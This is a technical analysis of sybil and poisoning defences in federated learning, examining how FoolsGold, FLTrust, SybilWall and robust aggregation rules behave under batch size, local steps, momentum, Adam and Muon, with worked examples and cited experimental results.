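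This protects the sum from dishonest servers, but not from poisoned updates. Del Pozzo and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol, and no server sees the individual updates that FoolsGold would compare. Honest servers can also end a round with slightly different models, because each continues without waiting for messages that may never arrive. A defence that attributes every difference between updates to the clients' data would have to allow for this.

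### The root dataset

FLTrust gives the server more power than FoolsGold does. FoolsGold computes its weights entirely from the clients' updates, so anyone with those updates and the settings could repeat the calculation. FLTrust's weights also depend on a reference update that the server computes from a root dataset it chose.

A dishonest server can therefore manipulate the result while applying the formula correctly. In the earlier example, the three honest clients had similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the reference, and both sybils had −0.2. If the server reverses the reference, every similarity changes sign, so the honest clients' scores become 0 and the sybils share all the weight.

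PRoVEFL's checks would not detect this. They establish that the servers multiplied the updates by the stated reference, but not that the reference came from honest training on clean data.

The server could commit to its root dataset before training starts. This would prevent it from changing the data in response to the clients' updates, but the data could already be poisoned. Publishing the dataset and the random choices used in training would let others inspect the data and recompute the reference. However, attackers could also compute the reference and tailor their updates to it, and a hospital might not be allowed to publish its patients' data.

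### Training without a server

Clients can avoid a central server by doing the aggregation themselves. In Giskard, for example, they jointly compute the result on hidden updates. Kasyap and colleagues consider another such framework, by Franzese and colleagues, sound in theory but impractical for large training tasks.

In decentralised learning, each participant, or node, trains a model, exchanges it with a few neighbours, and combines their models with its own. No node controls the whole process, but no node receives all the updates either, which is a problem for FoolsGold. If an attacker connects each sybil to a different honest node, each of those nodes receives only one sybil's model and can't compare it with the others'.

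*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) proposes SybilWall to deal with this. SybilWall combines a similarity-based rule derived from FoolsGold with gossip, in which nodes randomly pass on information from other parts of the network. Suppose a node has two honest neighbours and one sybil, and each pair of the three has a similarity of 0.1. FoolsGold would give the sybil full weight. If gossip brings in the history of a second sybil with a similarity of 0.95 to the first, the first sybil's weight falls to 0.

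In tests on four datasets, SybilWall was the only method with consistent accuracy across attacks, while FoolsGold protected poorly in the decentralised setting. Attackers with fewer sybils were more successful against SybilWall, which fits FoolsGold's weakness against lone attackers. Werthenbach and Pouwelse conclude that SybilWall makes creating many sybils less worthwhile.

A node can trust its own aggregation, but it now has to trust its neighbours in other ways. They receive its model after every round of training, so they can try to reconstruct its data, as a dishonest server could. Any sybils among them could copy the node's model to make the node look like a sybil, as in the Mimic attack. A malicious node can also send different models to different neighbours, who would have to compare what they received to detect this.

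## Plain SGD and the update history

Even an honest server that can read every update must still infer what each client is teaching the model. SGD makes this possible because every update estimates a gradient. If $f_i$ is the average error on client $i$'s data and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the client sends

$$\Delta_{i,t} = -\eta\,\big(\nabla f_i(w_t) + \xi_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $\xi_{i,t}$ is the random error from using a batch instead of all of client $i$'s data, and it averages to zero over the possible batches. Since $w_t$ is the same for every client, their expected updates differ only if their data differs.

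The softmax gradient from the image-recovery example, $(p_c-y_c)\,x$ for class $c$, shows how much the direction reveals. If all parameters of the MNIST classifier start at zero, every class has a probability of 0.1, so the factor $p_c-y_c$ is −0.9 for the labelled class and 0.1 for the other nine. The factors for two different labels have a cosine similarity of −0.11. The similarity between the first updates of two clients with different labels is this value multiplied by the similarity of their average images.

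Honest clients with different digits therefore start with slightly negative similarities. A sybil that labels 1s as 7s has the same factors as the honest client with the 7s, so its similarity to that client is the full similarity between an average 1 and an average 7. Its similarity to the client with the real 1s is −0.11. The honest client most at risk is the one whose real class is the attacker's false label, which fits the false positives on 7s and on "Normal" traffic.

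### Batch size

Full-batch training would set $\xi_{i,t}$ to zero and make clones' updates identical, unless the sybils added noise. With random batches, similarity depends on the batch size. Fung and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 100 examples against five sybils. The attack rate was at or near zero on MNIST and KDDCup at every size. On Amazon, where no client had more than 50 examples, the defence failed only at a batch size of one, with an attack rate of 4.76 per cent. They attribute this to the large number of features, which they say makes similarities vary more.

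A likelier reason is that two product reviews share few words. Suppose the gradients of any two poisoned reviews have equal length and a similarity of $c$. Two batches of $b$ different reviews then have a similarity of

$$\frac{c\,b}{1+(b-1)\,c}$$

| Batch size | Similarity if $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |

Sybils that send one review at a time would keep full weight, while those that send ten at a time would lose all of it. Adding up the updates from $T$ rounds has the same effect as using a batch $T$ times as large, as long as the model changes little over those rounds. Ten rounds of single reviews would therefore also give 0.71. Fung and colleagues left the update history off by default, so the Amazon test probably did not benefit from it.

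Larger batches also help rules that exclude outliers. Li and colleagues varied the batch size from 64 to 2,500, which was all of a client's data, on IID CIFAR-10 under the A Little Is Enough attack. Most rules became more robust as batches grew, although only clustering with a length limit reached acceptable accuracy. With FoolsGold, however, large batches of IID data would make honest clients look like sybils, because their gradients would be almost the same.

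### Where the histories point

Suppose the sybils have no weight and training settles at the honest clients' optimum, $w^*$. We can split a client's history into three parts:

$$H_i = -\eta T\,\nabla f_i(w^*)\;-\;\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\nabla f_i(w_t)-\nabla f_i(w^*)\big)\;-\;\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_{i,t}$$

The first part grows in proportion to $T$. The middle part comes from the early descent and stops growing once the model has settled. The noise grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. In the long run, the history therefore points along $-\nabla f_i(w^*)$, the direction in which the client's own loss falls fastest from the finished model.

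The derivation assumes that clients participate in every round, take one step per round and share a constant learning rate. Their random errors must be independent between rounds and have bounded variance. The weights must stop changing, and the model must approach $w^*$ quickly and stay close to it, whereas a deep network may keep drifting. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the early rounds count for more and may always dominate.

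Sybils with the same poisoned data have equal expected updates in every round, wherever the model is, so their histories align. The noise in their updates matters less over the rounds as long as their shared gradient does not vanish, and that gradient normally won't vanish at an optimum $w^*$ that contradicts their labels.

Honest clients behave differently. At $w^*$ their gradients $g_i$ add up to zero, because otherwise the model would keep moving. If all $n$ gradients have length $L$ and a mean pairwise cosine similarity of $\bar c$, then

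$$0=\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2 = nL^2 + n(n-1)L^2\,\bar c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar c = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

For ten honest clients the mean is about −0.11. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect from earlier research. When each client keeps a decaying total of its past gradients, non-IID data makes these totals drift apart. This drift harms rules that rely on agreement, but it should help FoolsGold.

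A low mean similarity does not protect every client, because FoolsGold uses each client's highest similarity to any other client. For example, the gradients (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to zero and have a mean pairwise similarity of −1/3, but each client's highest similarity is 1 because another client has the same gradient.

The printed algorithm also mishandles negative similarities. Pardoning multiplies $cs_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$, which is negative if client $i$'s highest similarity is below zero and client $j$'s is above zero. Suppose an honest client has a similarity of −0.5 to every other client, including two sybils whose similarity to each other is 0.95. Pardoning changes the honest client's similarity to the sybils from −0.5 to +0.26, which counts against it. Setting negative similarities to 0 before pardoning would prevent this.

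### When honest clients want the same model

With IID data, all honest clients have nearly the same optimum, so their gradients almost vanish at $w^*$. Most of each client's update history then comes from the early descent, which all honest clients share.

A model with two parameters shows the change from early to late training. It starts at (0, 0), and each client's error is half the squared distance to that client's own optimum. Client A's optimum is (10, 1) and client B's is (10, −1), so $w^*$ is (10, 0). With $\eta=0.05$ and no noise, the two updates together move the model a tenth of the remaining distance to $w^*$ each round.

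| Rounds | History of A | History of B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.05) | (0.5, −0.05) | 0.98 |
| 10 | (3.3, 0.5) | (3.3, −0.5) | 0.95 |
| 100 | (5, 5) | (5, −5) | 0 |
| 1,000 | (5, 50) | (5, −50) | −0.98 |

A and B look like colluders for the first ten rounds but like opponents by the end. If their optima were ten times closer, at (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), their similarity would still be 0.98 after 100 rounds and would reach 0 only after 1,000.

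Noise also makes the update histories of IID clients differ, because it keeps growing after the early descent ends. Fung and colleagues plotted the output-layer histories of ten honest clients and five sybils on VGGFace2, and the sybils' histories stood out even when the honest clients held uniform samples.

Honest clients' gradients can also vanish on non-IID data if one model fits every client's data. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019) tested this in *Clustered Federated Learning* with two clients on MNIST. When one client had the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9, the length of their updates fell towards zero over 1,000 rounds. When both had the same digits but some were labelled differently, their updates stayed long and even grew, although the average update still went to zero.

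Sattler and colleagues use this to group honest clients whose data require different models. With two conflicting distributions, the gradients at $w^*$ must cancel, so clients from the same distribution have a similarity of 1 and clients from different ones have −1. In practice each client has only a sample of its distribution, which shifts its gradient. If the shift is at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the true gradient's length, two clients from one distribution have a similarity of at least $1-2\gamma^2$. A $\gamma$ of up to about 0.43 guarantees a similarity of at least 0.62, at which FoolsGold usually removes all of a client's weight. The bound applies to sybils that hold different samples of the same poisoned data.

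Honest clients who share a minority view can also send similar updates. Sattler and colleagues imagine clients training a model to judge attractiveness, where half of them like glasses and half do not. The updates within each half would align as closely as those from a group of sybils. In their experiments, 20 clients formed four groups, each with a different pair of labels swapped, such as 1 and 7. The similarities between updates separated the groups correctly after about ten rounds.

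### The convergence proof

The appendix in both versions of the FoolsGold paper describes the histories differently. It defines a client's ideal gradient as $v_i = w_i^*-w_0$, the vector from the starting model to the best model for that client's data. All sybils have the same ideal gradient $v_m$, and the appendix states that their histories approach $v_m+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is an error caused by honest clients.

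This would be correct for a client that trained alone, because its updates would add up to the distance the model had moved. With several clients, only the weighted sum of all their updates equals that distance. In the table above, the two histories add up to (10, 0) after both 100 and 1,000 rounds, while each history keeps growing. A sybil with no weight does not move the model, so its history and $\epsilon$ both grow without limit.

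The conclusion about sybils still holds, since $\epsilon$ is the same for all clones apart from noise. But the argument about honest clients fails, because FoolsGold compares update histories. Even if honest clients' ideal gradients have low similarities, as assumed, it doesn't follow that FoolsGold gives those clients full weight.

Suppose three honest clients, A, B and C, start at (0, 0) and have the same kind of error function, with optima at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −10) respectively. The ideal gradients of A and B are perpendicular, and both point away from C's, so the appendix's condition holds. Training with equal weights would settle at (0, −2.67), where the similarity between the histories of A and B tends towards 0.86. If the server sets negative similarities to 0, A and B lose all their weight. The model then moves to C's optimum, which raises the similarity between A and B to 0.98.

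Another step in the proof is sound. If the weights reach exactly 1 for honest clients and 0 for sybils, and stay there, the remaining training is the same as training without the sybils. But the proof gives no limit on how long the weights take to reach those values, so it cannot give a convergence rate for the whole process.

The $O(1/T^2)$ rate is also wrong for SGD. The appendix takes it from "the convergence analysis of SGD" with a constant learning rate, but noise normally prevents the error from reaching zero in that setting. For the error function $\tfrac12 w^2$ with a noise variance of 1, the mean squared distance from the optimum settles at $\eta/(2-\eta)$, which is 0.053 for $\eta=0.1$. A smaller learning rate reduces this distance, but more rounds do not.

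Allouah and colleagues give a bound of the standard form for federated training with a robust rule. With fixed learning rates, one term falls as $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and the others do not depend on $T$. If the learning rate is chosen to suit the planned number of rounds, the slowest of the shrinking terms falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. For convex problems, the usual SGD rates are $1/\sqrt{T}$, or $1/T$ under strong convexity. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds at $1/\sqrt{T}$, but only about three times as many at $1/T^2$.

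### Many steps before an update

Under FedAvg, only a client's first local step uses the gradient at the shared model. As the client keeps training, its update becomes the displacement towards its own optimum, which can point in a different direction from the first step.

Suppose the shared model is at (0, 0), client A's optimum is (1, 10) and client B's is (−1, 10). Each client's error is

$$\tfrac12\,(w_1-a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{20}\,(w_2-10)^2$$

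where $a$ is 1 for A and −1 for B. The second parameter's optimum is ten times as far away, but the error is ten times less sensitive to it, so both parameters start with gradients of the same size. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Local steps | Update of A | Update of B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.10) | (−0.10, 0.10) | 0 |
| 10 | (0.65, 0.96) | (−0.65, 0.96) | 0.37 |
| 50 | (0.99, 3.95) | (−0.99, 3.95) | 0.88 |
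| No limit | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | 0.98 |

FoolsGold would give both clients full weight after one local step, but after 50 steps they are similar enough that it would exclude both if another client were more distinctive. If the optima had been (1, 10) and (1, −10), the similarity would have fallen from 0 to −0.88 instead.

Different step counts can also make updates from clients with identical data less similar. If one clone of A takes one step and another takes 50, their updates have a cosine similarity of 0.86 instead of 1. Honest clients can differ in this way too, because a FedAvg client with more data takes more steps per pass. With one step, the learning rate changes only an update's length, which doesn't affect cosine similarity, but with many steps it also changes the direction.

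A low learning rate keeps the update close to a gradient. If A and B take 50 steps at 0.002 instead of 0.1, their similarity is only 0.04. Sattler and colleagues make the same argument for smooth error functions. But in their experiments, updates from three passes over the data separated the groups better than true gradients did, so a multi-step update can be a more useful signal than a gradient.

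Extra local steps can make honest clients' updates more alike or less alike. Li and colleagues found that the similarities between single-gradient updates varied widely, and many were negative, on both IID and non-IID data. After 50 local steps, IID clients' updates had almost identical directions, while non-IID clients' updates were less alike. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) reports that FedAvg updates were almost perpendicular on average, and less alike than single-gradient updates, when 50 clients per round trained a model to predict words in Stack Overflow posts. The difference is probably due to the data, because extra steps average out batch noise, which brings out a shared direction in IID data and differences between users' writing in the Stack Overflow data.

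Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with FedSGD and FedAvg on MNIST clients that each held a single digit, using label-flipping and backdoor attacks with up to nine sybils. They found a negligible difference between FedSGD and FedAvg and used only FedSGD afterwards. No two honest clients shared a digit, so the test does not cover the IID case, where local steps are most likely to make honest clients look like sybils.

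### Local steps under other robust rules

For rules that exclude outliers, more local steps can be an advantage. Allouah and colleagues find that Byzantine clients cause an error that never disappears, of order

$$\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of local steps, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the batch noise, $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' data differs, and $\kappa$ depends on the aggregation rule and the share of attackers. If $\sigma^2$ is 4 and $\zeta^2$ is 1, the bracket falls from 5 with one step to 1.1 with 35. More steps cannot reduce the part due to differences in data. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi had the error growing with $K$.

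The improvement requires clients to lower their learning rate in proportion to $1/K$, so they do not move too far from the shared model. Allouah and colleagues did this in tests with 5 to 35 steps and 150 clients, 30 of them malicious on FEMNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. More steps increased accuracy under the stronger of four attacks.

Li and colleagues compared one step with 50, without reducing the learning rate. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the A Little Is Enough attack, with five of 20 clients malicious.

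| | IID, attack, 1 step | IID, attack, 50 steps | Non-IID, no attack, 1 step | Non-IID, no attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.0 | 78.1 | 81.2 | 63.4 |
| Krum | 10.0 | 75.6 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| Median | 10.0 | 76.5 | 10.0 | 57.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 10.0 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 63.0 |

On IID data, honest updates vary less after 50 local steps than after one, so a malicious update can deviate much less without standing out. On non-IID data, the plain average and the trimmed mean do about 18 percentage points worse with 50 local steps, even without an attacker. The comparison is not entirely even, because the one-step runs had 6,000 rounds while the others had 600 rounds of 50 steps, which is five times as many steps in total.

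Neither study included FoolsGold. The closer agreement among IID clients would be a risk for FoolsGold whenever a client with unusual data also takes part.

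## Momentum, Adam and Muon

Apart from batch noise, an SGD update points along the client's gradient, so the angle between two updates reflects how the clients' data differs. Many other optimisers transform the gradient before applying it. Momentum mixes it with earlier gradients, Adam rescales it separately for each parameter, and Muon rescales it one whole weight matrix at a time. All three can change the angle between two clients' updates even when their data stays the same.

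This matters only if the clients apply the optimiser before sending their updates. If they send plain gradients, the server can compare and combine them, then run any optimiser on the result.

### Momentum with a shared buffer

Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of gradients, called the buffer:

$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,m_t$$

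Here $g_t$ is the gradient in round $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\beta$ is often 0.9. In one version of federated momentum, the server sends every client the same buffer $\bar m$, and client $i$ returns $m_i = \beta\,\bar m + (1-\beta)\,g_i$.

The shared part makes all clients look alike. Suppose that the buffer has length 1 and that two clients have gradients of length 1, perpendicular to each other and to the buffer. Under plain SGD their updates would have a similarity of 0. With $\beta=0.9$, it is

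$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.988$$

If the two gradients have a similarity of $c$ instead of 0, the result is $1-(1-c)/82$. The buffer therefore divides every client's distance from a similarity of 1 by 82.

No fixed threshold designed for SGD works at these similarities. FedGraph, for example, links clients with a similarity above 0.8, so it would link all of them. FoolsGold does better because it divides by the largest value. In the five-client example, honest client B has a highest similarity of 0.1 and each sybil has 0.95. The shared buffer raises these to 0.9890 and 0.9994. Subtracting them from 1 gives 0.0110 and 0.0006, but their ratio is still 0.056, so the sybils still get no weight.

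That only works if the updates reach the server with almost no noise. If compression or privacy protection adds independent noise to every update, and the noise's squared length is 1.7 per cent of the update's, both sybils get full weight. If clients sent plain gradients with the same proportion of noise, the sybils would still get no weight.

Since the server knows the buffer, it can also recover each gradient:

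$$g_i = \frac{m_i - \beta\,\bar m}{1-\beta}$$

This restores the original angles, which a defence with a fixed threshold needs, but it does not remove the noise. In this example, the noise has a larger norm than the part of the update from the client's own gradient.

### Adam and the sign of the gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. The first moment $m$ averages the gradients, and the second moment $v$ averages their squares:

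$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The usual settings are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\eta_t$ includes a correction for both averages starting at zero.

In the first round, $m$ is proportional to the gradient and $\sqrt v$ to its absolute value. Their ratio depends only on the gradient's sign, so every parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. As a result, unrelated gradients can produce identical steps, and a small change to a gradient can produce an unrelated step. The table leaves out the learning rate and the minus sign.

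| Gradients of two clients | Similarity | First Adam steps | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) | 0.02 | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) | 0.9998 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |

The MNIST classifier shows the risk for honest clients. When all its parameters are zero, the gradient factors for two different digits have a similarity of −0.11 under SGD. Adam changes each digit's factors to −1 for the labelled class and 1 for the other nine, which raises the similarity to 0.6. Honest clients with different digits would therefore look fairly similar at the start of training, especially if the digits cover the same pixels.

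Sybils can benefit from the opposite effect. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and the sybils' shared goal gives 100 parameters a gradient of 1. The gradients of the other 9,900 are only random batch errors of 0.01 in either direction. Two sybils' gradients have a similarity of 0.99, but their first Adam steps have a similarity of about 0.01, because Adam makes the random errors as large as the signal. If each sybil keeps its own moments, averaging eventually removes some of the noise, but the similarity reaches only about 0.16.

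Sybils can also cause this deliberately. In the second row of the table, two attackers push the first parameter in the same direction and differ only in the sign of a tiny gradient. Their Adam steps are perpendicular, so FoolsGold could give both full weight. When the server adds the steps, the differences cancel and the shared push remains.

### Hiding a gradient behind ordinary parameters

The objection that defences designed for SGD may fail under Adam goes back to Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Robust Federated Recommendation System* (2020). They used Adam because SGD often trains recommender systems poorly, partly because each user rates only a few items. In their system, the server sends clients the averages of their parameters and both Adam moments. Each client takes one Adam step from these averages and returns its updated parameters and moments.

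Adam's step is the first moment divided by the square root of the second. A larger gradient raises both, so two very different gradients can produce the same step. Suppose every client had a gradient of 1 for some parameter in the first round, so the average moments are 0.1 and 0.001. The table shows what two clients could send in the second round.

| | Gradient | First moment | Second moment | First moment divided by root of second |
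|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.00104 | 3.41 |
| Attacker | 10.7 | 1.16 | 0.116 | 3.41 |

Both clients return the same value for the parameter, but the attacker's first moment is more than ten times as large as the other client's. The server averages the moments too, so the attacker influences the step that every client takes in the next round. Comparing only parameters does not detect this. Checking that the parameters follow from the moments does not detect it either, because the attacker has applied Adam correctly.

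Chen and colleagues call this camouflage and give a formula for the hidden gradient. They acknowledge that some parameters allow no camouflage, but argue that an attacker will find enough that do in a large model. That seems optimistic later in training. If a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, both moments are close to 1, and another gradient of 1 gives a ratio of 1. The formula returns a hidden gradient of −21, which gives a ratio of −1, so the step has the right size but the wrong direction. With the usual settings, only honest gradients above 51 have a hidden gradient that gives the same ratio in this case.

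The experiments support the general concern more than the defence. Chen and colleagues plotted the parameters and gradients of 58 honest and 32 Byzantine clients in round 24, which was chosen at random. The two groups were harder to tell apart by their parameters than by their gradients. In another test, on a system with no defence, the quality of the recommendations fell when 40 per cent of clients used camouflage. This shows that camouflage does damage, but not that it gets past a defence.

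Their remedy is to recover each client's gradient from its first moment and compare the gradients:

$$g_i = \frac{m_i-\beta_1\,\bar m}{1-\beta_1}$$

In the example, this gives $(1.16-0.09)/0.1 = 10.7$ for the attacker and 0.2 for the honest client. The server then selects clients with Krum. On four datasets with 20 to 40 per cent Byzantine clients, this combination worked better than Krum on the parameters, the trimmed mean or a geometric median. On data from the music service Last.fm with 40 per cent attackers, it improved the accuracy of the top recommendation by 33.7 per cent over the best alternative. The attackers in this comparison only reversed their gradients. Chen and colleagues did not test their defence against camouflage, on the grounds that the other defences could not detect it at all.

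For the remedy to work, clients must send their first moments, and the server must know the average they started from. In Chen and colleagues' method, clients send both moments and the parameters, three times as much data as a gradient alone. When each client takes only one step per round, clients could more simply send plain gradients and leave Adam to the server, which would make camouflage impossible. With several local steps, the first moment gives the server only a weighted sum of gradients from different points in training, with the most weight on the latest.

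### Momentum as a defence

Chen and colleagues treat momentum as something that hides attackers, because all their clients share the same moments. Momentum can also expose attackers if each client keeps its own buffer:

$$m_{i,t} = \beta\,m_{i,t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}$$

Researchers call this worker momentum. The buffer then contains only the client's own gradients, and averaging them reduces the noise from random batches. If the noise is independent between batches, its variance falls by a factor of $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 19 for $\beta=0.9$ and 199 for $\beta=0.99$.

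Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed why a defence may need momentum. They studied attacks that shift the model slightly in the same direction in every round. Suppose honest gradients for one parameter average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and attackers always send 0.5. No single message looks suspicious. With $\beta=0.99$, the honest clients' momentum buffers have a standard deviation of only 0.07, so a buffer that stays at 0.5 is about seven standard deviations from the average.

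They also proved that rules without a memory cannot solve this problem. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean would all give the same results if someone shuffled the clients' identities before every round. For any such rule there are simple training problems on which the error never falls below an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of attackers, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the batch noise and $\mu$ measures how sharply the average error curves upwards around its minimum. More rounds do not help. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, point out that the noise is essential to this result. If clients send exact gradients, a rule without a memory can come within a constant factor of the best possible error.

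Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with worker momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the error goes to zero as training continues if the data are IID, the share of attackers is limited and the set of malicious clients is fixed. If different clients could be malicious in each round, no method would converge. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to keep out sybils, but FoolsGold is designed for systems where such checks fail.

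On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved all five robust rules tested. Unlike FoolsGold, none of the five treats similarity as suspicious. The effect of worker momentum on FoolsGold depends on the honest clients' data. The table assumes that each client's true gradient stays the same while its batch noise varies.

| | Single gradients | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
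| Two sybils with erratic updates | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Two honest clients, IID data | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Two honest clients, perpendicular true gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With single gradients, FoolsGold gives every client full weight, including the sybils. With momentum ($\beta=0.9$), it removes the sybils if the honest clients' true gradients are perpendicular. If the honest data is IID, the sybils keep a weight of about 0.66, because momentum also brings out the direction that the honest clients share.

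FoolsGold already has a memory when it uses update histories, and worker momentum hardly changes them. The sum of a client's buffers over $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{i,t} = \sum_{s=1}^{T}\big(1-\beta^{\,T-s+1}\big)\,g_{i,s}$$

With $\beta=0.9$, a gradient from 20 rounds ago has 89 per cent of its full weight, and older ones have more. Only the most recent gradients have much less weight than under SGD. Worker momentum therefore matters most when the server compares single updates, as in Fung and colleagues' main experiments.

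### Attackers that follow the history

The server's use of history also gives attackers something to exploit. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a rule called centred clipping, which starts from the combined momentum of the previous round, $v$. It limits how far each client can pull the result away from that point:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|m_i-v\|}\right)$$

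A client within distance $\tau$ of $v$ has its full effect, while one farther away counts as if it were at distance $\tau$. Attackers can work out $v$ by dividing the last change in the model by the learning rate.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) describes an attack that relies on momentum. The attackers start from the server's reference point instead of the current honest average, and add a vector perpendicular to that reference point. The server does not clip the added vector if its length is at most $\tau$. Momentum makes the reference point change slowly, so the added vectors point in nearly the same direction in every round and their effects accumulate.

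An experiment with the older A Little Is Enough attack shows how much this accumulation matters. When the attackers reversed the direction of their shift every round, the model trained normally under the trimmed mean. In the ordinary version, momentum made the shifts more consistent over time. On IID CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between consecutive shifts was 0.94 without momentum, 0.995 with $\beta=0.9$ and 0.999 with $\beta=0.99$.

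Attackers who follow the server's reference can look more trustworthy than honest clients. The next table shows average cosine similarity to the previous combined momentum on IID CIFAR-10, with $\tau=0.1$.

| | No momentum | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clients' average | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Attackers | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

A defence that trusted clients for resembling the last update would therefore favour the attackers. Özfatura and colleagues report that their attack reduced accuracy by up to 33 per cent under centred clipping and other robust rules. They propose dividing the clients into groups and clipping each group's updates in turn, using a different reference point for each group that attackers cannot easily predict.

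FoolsGold might do better against this attack, since in the published version all attackers send the same malicious vector, so their updates would have a similarity of 1 to each other. But the attackers could add noise that cancels out, and on IID data strong momentum would make honest clients look similar too.

### Momentum on non-IID data

To avoid the drift between honest clients' buffers that weakens worker momentum on non-IID data, Xu and colleagues keep the only buffer on the server. Clients send plain gradients, and a robust rule combines them into $\nabla_t$. The server then applies Nesterov's version of momentum, which gives the latest gradient extra weight:

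$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t+\nabla_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t-\eta\,(\beta z_{t+1}+\nabla_t)$$

They tested this on non-IID CIFAR-10 with Krum as the robust rule. Under the Mimic attack, in which attackers copy one honest client, accuracy was 13.8 percentage points above the next best method's with 20 per cent attackers and 10.2 points above it with 30 per cent. Under an attack that sends the reversed average gradient, an older form of server momentum beat its worker version by about six points. On IID CIFAR-10, however, the worker methods withstood attacks better than the older server methods.

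A method with Adam-type momentum on the clients had more serious problems. When attackers flipped their labels on IID CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 12 per cent, barely above guessing. On non-IID tweets from Sentiment140, it failed to train even without an attack. These results come from one method, which also compresses updates, so they don't show that every use of Adam would fail.

Server momentum leaves the angles between clients' gradients unchanged, so it is compatible with FoolsGold. But it cannot correct a bad aggregation, and a small error that recurs every round will accumulate in the momentum buffer. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, Xu and colleagues' method collapsed with Krum but reached high accuracy with centred clipping.

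Non-IID data also lowers the share of attackers that any such method can tolerate. Gaucher and colleagues assume that, at any point in training, the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean is at most $G^2+B^2L^2$, where $L$ is the length of the mean gradient and the constants $G$ and $B$ describe how much honest clients differ. No algorithm can give a useful guarantee for all such problems if the share of Byzantine clients exceeds $1/(2+B^2)$. This limit is half of the clients when $B$ is 0, but only a quarter when $B^2$ is 2.

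### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats the parameters of each layer as a matrix. It takes the momentum matrix $M$, splits it into perpendicular directions with a singular value decomposition, and makes the step equally large in each direction:

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t-\eta\,UV^{\top}$$

The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called singular values, measure the strength of each direction. Muon in effect replaces them all with 1, a step called orthogonalisation. It uses an approximation that is faster than computing $\Sigma$ exactly.

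For diagonal matrices, Muon's step has the same effect as Adam's first step. If two clients have momentum matrices with diagonals (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), both steps have the diagonal (1, 1), and the similarity rises from 0.02 to 1. If the diagonals are (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), the similarity falls from almost 1 to 0. Adam rescales each parameter separately, whereas Muon rescales directions that can involve a whole layer.

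Running Muon on the clients also causes problems when there is no attack. *FEDMUON* (Takezawa, Koloskova and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each client orthogonalises its own momentum and the server averages the steps, training can get stuck at the starting point. For example, orthogonalising a matrix with one entry leaves only its sign. If two clients have momenta of 3 and −1, the average is 1, so the model should move. After orthogonalisation, the momenta are 1 and −1, which average to zero.

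Takezawa and colleagues correct each client's momentum before orthogonalising it. The client subtracts an estimate of its own average gradient and adds an estimate of the average across all clients. Honest clients then all move in roughly the direction that suits the whole group. This helps training but would be a serious problem for FoolsGold, because honest clients with very different data would return similar models. Each client also sends its uncorrected momentum, which the server could compare instead. The server would need a way to check that the momentum matches the model, since a sybil could send a harmless momentum vector with a poisoned model.

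### Robust aggregation before orthogonalisation

*Byzantine-Robust Muon*, by Malinovsky and colleagues, instead has each client send its own momentum to the server, which combines the momenta with a robust rule and then orthogonalises the result. The robust rule therefore works with the angles between the clients' momenta before Muon can distort them.

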